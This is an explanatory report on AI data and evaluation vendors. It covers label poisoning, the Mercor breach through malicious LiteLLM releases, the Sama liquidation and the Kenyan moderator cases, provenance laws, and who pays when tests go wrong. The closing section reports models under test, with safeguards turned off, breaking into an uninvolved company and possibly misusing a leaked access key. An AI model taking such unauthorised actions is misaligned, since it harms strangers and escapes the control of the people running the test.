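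The developer can then decide whether the chatbot needs retraining. If the reward models differ only on whether a joke is funny, the developer can reasonably keep the chatbot and record the fault. If they differ on drug doses, it should at least test the chatbot on drug doses and restrict those answers until the fault is fixed. Extra training on clean labels costs less than starting again from a saved copy, but the mixed results of the poisoning experiments suggest it is less certain to work.

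### The break-in at Mercor

The Mercor breach of spring 2026 began with software that neither Mercor nor its customers had written. A hacking group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy, a security scanner, and obtained the login details of a maintainer of LiteLLM, the gateway software involved in the Delve dispute. On 27 March, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the group used those details to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the public site where programmers download Python code.

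One version ran its harmful code when a program loaded part of LiteLLM. The other ran it every time Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Both collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers.

The poisoned versions were online for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM had 97 million downloads a month, or about 90,000 every 40 minutes on average. Many of those would have been older, safe versions, because careful companies set their software to install only versions they have already checked. A company that installed a poisoned version had to replace every key on the machine, because deleting LiteLLM wouldn't stop the attackers from using keys they had already taken.

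Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, and told Nolan that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were working on it. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. It published samples that appeared to include workplace messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

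The Next Web reported the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's own finding. Two days later, TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) noted that Mercor had not validated it. The Next Web's more detailed claims come from court filings and the hackers: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Those numbers add up to about four terabytes, but that isn't independent confirmation if they all came from the hackers. The published samples are better evidence that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but they don't show how much.

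After the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic, also a customer, declined to comment when The Wall Street Journal asked in April.

Contractors on Meta's projects immediately lost hours and income when it paused work, though they had done nothing wrong. A developer can avoid this by agreeing in the contract to pay workers for a minimum number of hours for a few weeks if it suspends work for reasons they didn't cause. That would also make workers less likely to hide a fault for fear of losing their income.

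Lisa Gill filed a class action against Mercor on 1 April, alleging that weak security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. By 22 April there were at least seven class actions, according to *USA* (Bindley, 2026), an extract from The Wall Street Journal. Some plaintiffs complained of more than the break-in, alleging that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with customers, used recorded job interviews to train AI, and trained customers' models on material that other companies might own. Mercor said it "strongly" disputed what it called speculative claims.

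If the plaintiffs prove their claim about other companies' material, Mercor's customers will have to trace that material through their own models, even if they lost no files in the breach.

By late November, Mercor did not appear to have published its investigators' findings, and Meta did not appear to have announced an end to its pause. No court seems to have ruled on the contractors' main allegations. OpenAI was still using Mercor in September, and by November Mercor's valuation was double its level at the time of the breach.

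### When rivals share a vendor

A developer's orders for labels can reveal which subjects its models are weak in. The vendor's instructions to workers reveal more, such as which answers the developer wants and how it selects data. A competitor can buy similar data from the same vendor, but those instructions may have taken years of experiments to write.

Sharing a vendor doesn't necessarily make a break-in more likely for any one developer. Suppose four developers each use a different vendor, and each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance that at least one developer suffers a breach is:

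1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

If four developers use separate vendors, each with an independent 5% risk of a breach, the chance that all four developers suffer one is less than one in 100,000. If they all use one vendor with the same risk, each developer still has a 5% chance of a breach, but a breach affects all four at once. A vendor that holds four companies' secrets is also more attractive to thieves, although it can afford better security than four small firms could.

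Bad labels can spread in the same way. If a vendor sends the same workers to four developers and those workers share a mistaken belief about a drug, all four chatbots may learn it. A developer that checks its chatbot against a rival's would then find that the two agree, even though both are wrong. The comparison would be more useful if the developer knew which vendors the rival had used, but companies rarely publish that.

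The more vendors a company uses, the harder it is to answer for all of them. Arends cites a March report by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, which found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediary companies for data work. A sensible compromise is to give the most sensitive subjects to a vendor that doesn't work for close rivals, and to require every vendor to delete instructions and old deliveries when the agreed retention period ends, so that they can't be stolen from the vendor later.

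### Who answers when the vendor is gone

*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that Sama was closing and selling its assets. The report relied on a letter to creditors that TIME had seen. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, had labelled data for Meta and OpenAI and moderated Facebook posts for Meta.

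Former moderators have been suing Sama and Meta in Kenya since 2022. Daniel Motaung, who brought the first case, says the companies misdescribed the job and neglected the mental health of people who had to watch graphic material. A second group of 184 moderators says Sama dismissed them for organising a union and the next vendor, Majorel, refused to hire them. According to a case summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they also allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them. The moderators' claims include human trafficking, and they are seeking $1.6 billion.

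Sama workers made similar complaints after labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI's safety systems. They described lasting trauma, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. OpenAI told TIME in 2023 that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health support.

Meta's lawyers also argued in court that Meta didn't employ the moderators and that a Kenyan employment court had no power over a company based elsewhere. A judge rejected the second argument in April 2023. Settlement talks later collapsed, and Foxglove, a British group supporting the moderators, accused Meta and Sama of making very little effort. Kenya's Court of Appeal let the cases go ahead in September 2024.

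Meta ended its labelling contract with Sama in April 2026, two months after the report on Meta's glasses, and Sama announced 1,108 redundancies. Meta said that Sama didn't meet its standards and that people review users' material only with the users' consent, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek summary of The Guardian's reporting. Sama replied that it offered competitive pay, full medical cover and psychological support. It had tried to keep the contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Oversight Lab, a campaign group, said workers got six days' notice.

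HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) reports speculation that Meta was distancing itself from the place where the privacy breaches happened. Kenya's data regulator had opened its own investigation of the glasses two weeks earlier. The timing is consistent with that speculation, but also with Meta having just discovered poor practice at a supplier.

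Losing one customer can ruin a vendor. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm, had checked working conditions at the vendor Sama, but Vota (2026) argues in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that it overlooked the danger of a big client leaving. A developer should ask a vendor what share of its revenue comes from its largest customer, particularly if the developer is that customer.

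A liquidation doesn't cancel claims against the vendor, but it usually reduces their value because creditors have to share limited money. Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, describes a US procedure called an assignment for the benefit of creditors. An independent person takes over the company's property, asks creditors to submit claims by a deadline and sells what is left, and the company's board has no further role. Sama may be using a different procedure.

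Suppose a vendor's property sells for $10 million. A bank with a legal claim on the property takes the $6 million it is owed. If the other creditors are owed $40 million, they share the remaining $4 million and get ten cents on the dollar, so a worker who won $50,000 in court would get $5,000.

Workers have good reason to sue both companies if the law lets them, because the moderators' claims against Meta don't depend on Sama's ability to pay. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*, a company news tracker, lists a headline from May or earlier about a Kenyan court ruling for 187 moderators against Meta and Sama. If the headline is accurate, the moderators have won at least one stage. But The Standard's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reported in late November that more than 100 former workers were still seeking accountability.

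Kenyan law could also change. Tech workers went to court in 2025 over a business bill that they blame on lobbying by large technology companies and their local contractors. Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*, reports that they call the bill a response to the lawsuits against Meta and Sama. If a law let workers sue only the vendor, they would have very little recourse once the vendor closed.

When a vendor closes, developers can also lose access to its work records, because the liquidator may switch off the server to save money or sell the database. The contract should therefore require the vendor to deposit copies of the records with an independent company every month. The developer could then still trace a bad worker's labels two years later, and a worker could still prove how many hours she had worked.

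### What the law requires, and from whom

Most of the laws and proposals put duties on the developer. Very few require anyone to check whether a label is genuine:

| Law or agreement | Who it reaches | Labels and provenance |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers; some vendors through their contracts | Developers must document where data came from, with stricter rules for high-risk systems |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign; evaluators indirectly | No check of individual labels |
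| Illinois SB 315 | Developers, with annual audits from 2028 | No duty aimed at labels |
| California SB 813 | Developers seeking certification, and the bodies that certify them | Depends on the certifier |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | No check of labels |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | No duty to check labels reported |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Vendors that run work platforms | None, but it limits how vendors monitor and remove workers |

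The AI Act comes closest to requiring a provenance check. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical documents, which the EU's AI Office can ask for, on the type and origin of their training and test data and how they obtained and selected it. A developer could still write "expert labels from a commercial vendor" without knowing that a chatbot had produced them.

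The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their developers must manage how they collect and label data, and check the data for errors and bias. A supplier of tools, services or processes used in such a system must agree in writing to give the developer the information it needs to comply. This could cover a labelling vendor. These duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

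The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to use qualified, independent outside evaluators for these models, with some exceptions, such as when they searched early and found nobody suitable. Because the developer makes that promise, the EU would hold the developer, rather than the evaluator, responsible for a missing evaluation.

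Safety audits such as those in Illinois generally compare a developer's conduct with its published safety plan. An auditor would have a clear reason to examine a vendor's labels only if the developer relied on them in the plan, for instance by claiming that doctors had graded the model's medical answers. Developers that want a useful audit should put such claims in the plan and let the auditor trace a sample of the labels to their source.

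The two California bills concern certifiers and auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection against lawsuits for injury or property damage. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Registration would make auditors easier to identify, but a registered auditor could still accept a vendor's records without checking them.

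Six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so nobody could sue under it if an auditor missed a fabricated dataset.

The EU's Platform Work Directive is the only measure in the table aimed mainly at vendors. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers companies, wherever they are based, that use automated systems to organise the work of people in the EU, including work done entirely online. If a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states must also give equivalent protection to people who work through an intermediary.

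The directive affects how a vendor can act on suspected AI use. If an automated system helps the vendor decide to suspend a worker's account or refuse payment, the vendor must give written reasons, and the worker can ask for a person to review the decision. A vendor working for OpenAI under the rule that reviewers never explain their suspicions would have trouble following both that rule and the directive in Europe. The directive also forbids platforms to identify a worker by searching a database of faces, but it allows them to compare a worker's face with the ID on her account.

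The directive doesn't protect someone in Nairobi, even if he works through an account registered in Spain. In the United States, workers often have to argue about their status in court. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that a recruiter treated thousands of students and others who trained AI models as independent contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and methods. In May 2025, Gazetteer SF reported on a wage suit that names both Scale AI and HireArt, the firm Scale used to hire contractors, so the worker doesn't have to guess which one a court will consider her employer.

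A similar argument could apply to developers. The more closely a developer controls a vendor's workers, the harder it is for the developer to deny responsibility for them. Grace worked for Sama, but she says Meta's own software recorded everything from her bathroom breaks to her daily output.

### When a test harms a stranger

None of these measures settles who pays if a model under test breaks into an uninvolved company, as happened in the tests built by Irregular. The AI Act mostly regulates what developers must do and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. It also doesn't cover testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute whether a test meets that condition when the model escapes by accident. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

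The victim would therefore probably rely on ordinary negligence law. In the United States, that usually means proving that someone's carelessness caused the loss. A company generally isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, though courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. It is liable for its own carelessness, and a developer that turned off a model's safeguards and never asked whether the test network was closed might itself have been careless.

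There is a good case for making the developer pay. The developer built the model, knows the most about its behavior, decides whether to switch off its safeguards, and profits from the eventual product. It also usually has more money than the vendor. If developers could pass the whole risk to vendors, they would have a reason to hire small firms with little to lose.

For example, suppose a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong and causing $10 million of damage to strangers. The average damage is $10,000 per test, so a $5,000 precaution that removes the risk is worth buying. But a vendor with only $2 million can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is $2,000 per test. If it considers only its own money, it will skip the precaution.

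The case for making the vendor pay is that the vendor controls the machines. Irregular could have tried to load a web page from its own network before every run, while a developer that sends in a model may not be able to see that network. A vendor may also run tests for several developers, so it can fix a fault once for all of them. If the developer always paid, the vendor would have less reason to look for faults.

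Each company could instead be fully liable to the victim, and the two could then divide the cost according to their contract or their share of the blame. The victim wouldn't have to work out which of them was to blame. In the example, the developer would also have a reason to pay for the $5,000 precaution, because the victim could recover from the developer whatever the vendor couldn't afford.

Vendors could reasonably object that joint liability exposes a small firm to a ruinous claim for a developer's mistake. Charities and university groups might stop testing, and developers might bring the tests in-house, where outsiders would learn less about the results. These are strong objections to unlimited liability for an evaluator that followed the agreed set-up, but they are much weaker when a vendor promised an offline network and never checked that it was offline.

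Joint liability with compulsory insurance seems the best of these options. The developer would make sure there was enough cover for the victim, and an insurer could refuse to cover any test without a recorded connection check. The contract could limit what a careful evaluator owes the developer without limiting what the victim can recover.

Dividing the blame would still be difficult if several developers' models were involved. If GPT-5.6 Sol had damaged a stranger's system with the access key that another company's model left in public during AISI's July tests, the victim might have had claims against both developers and the British government. Working out what each owed would require detailed records of each run.
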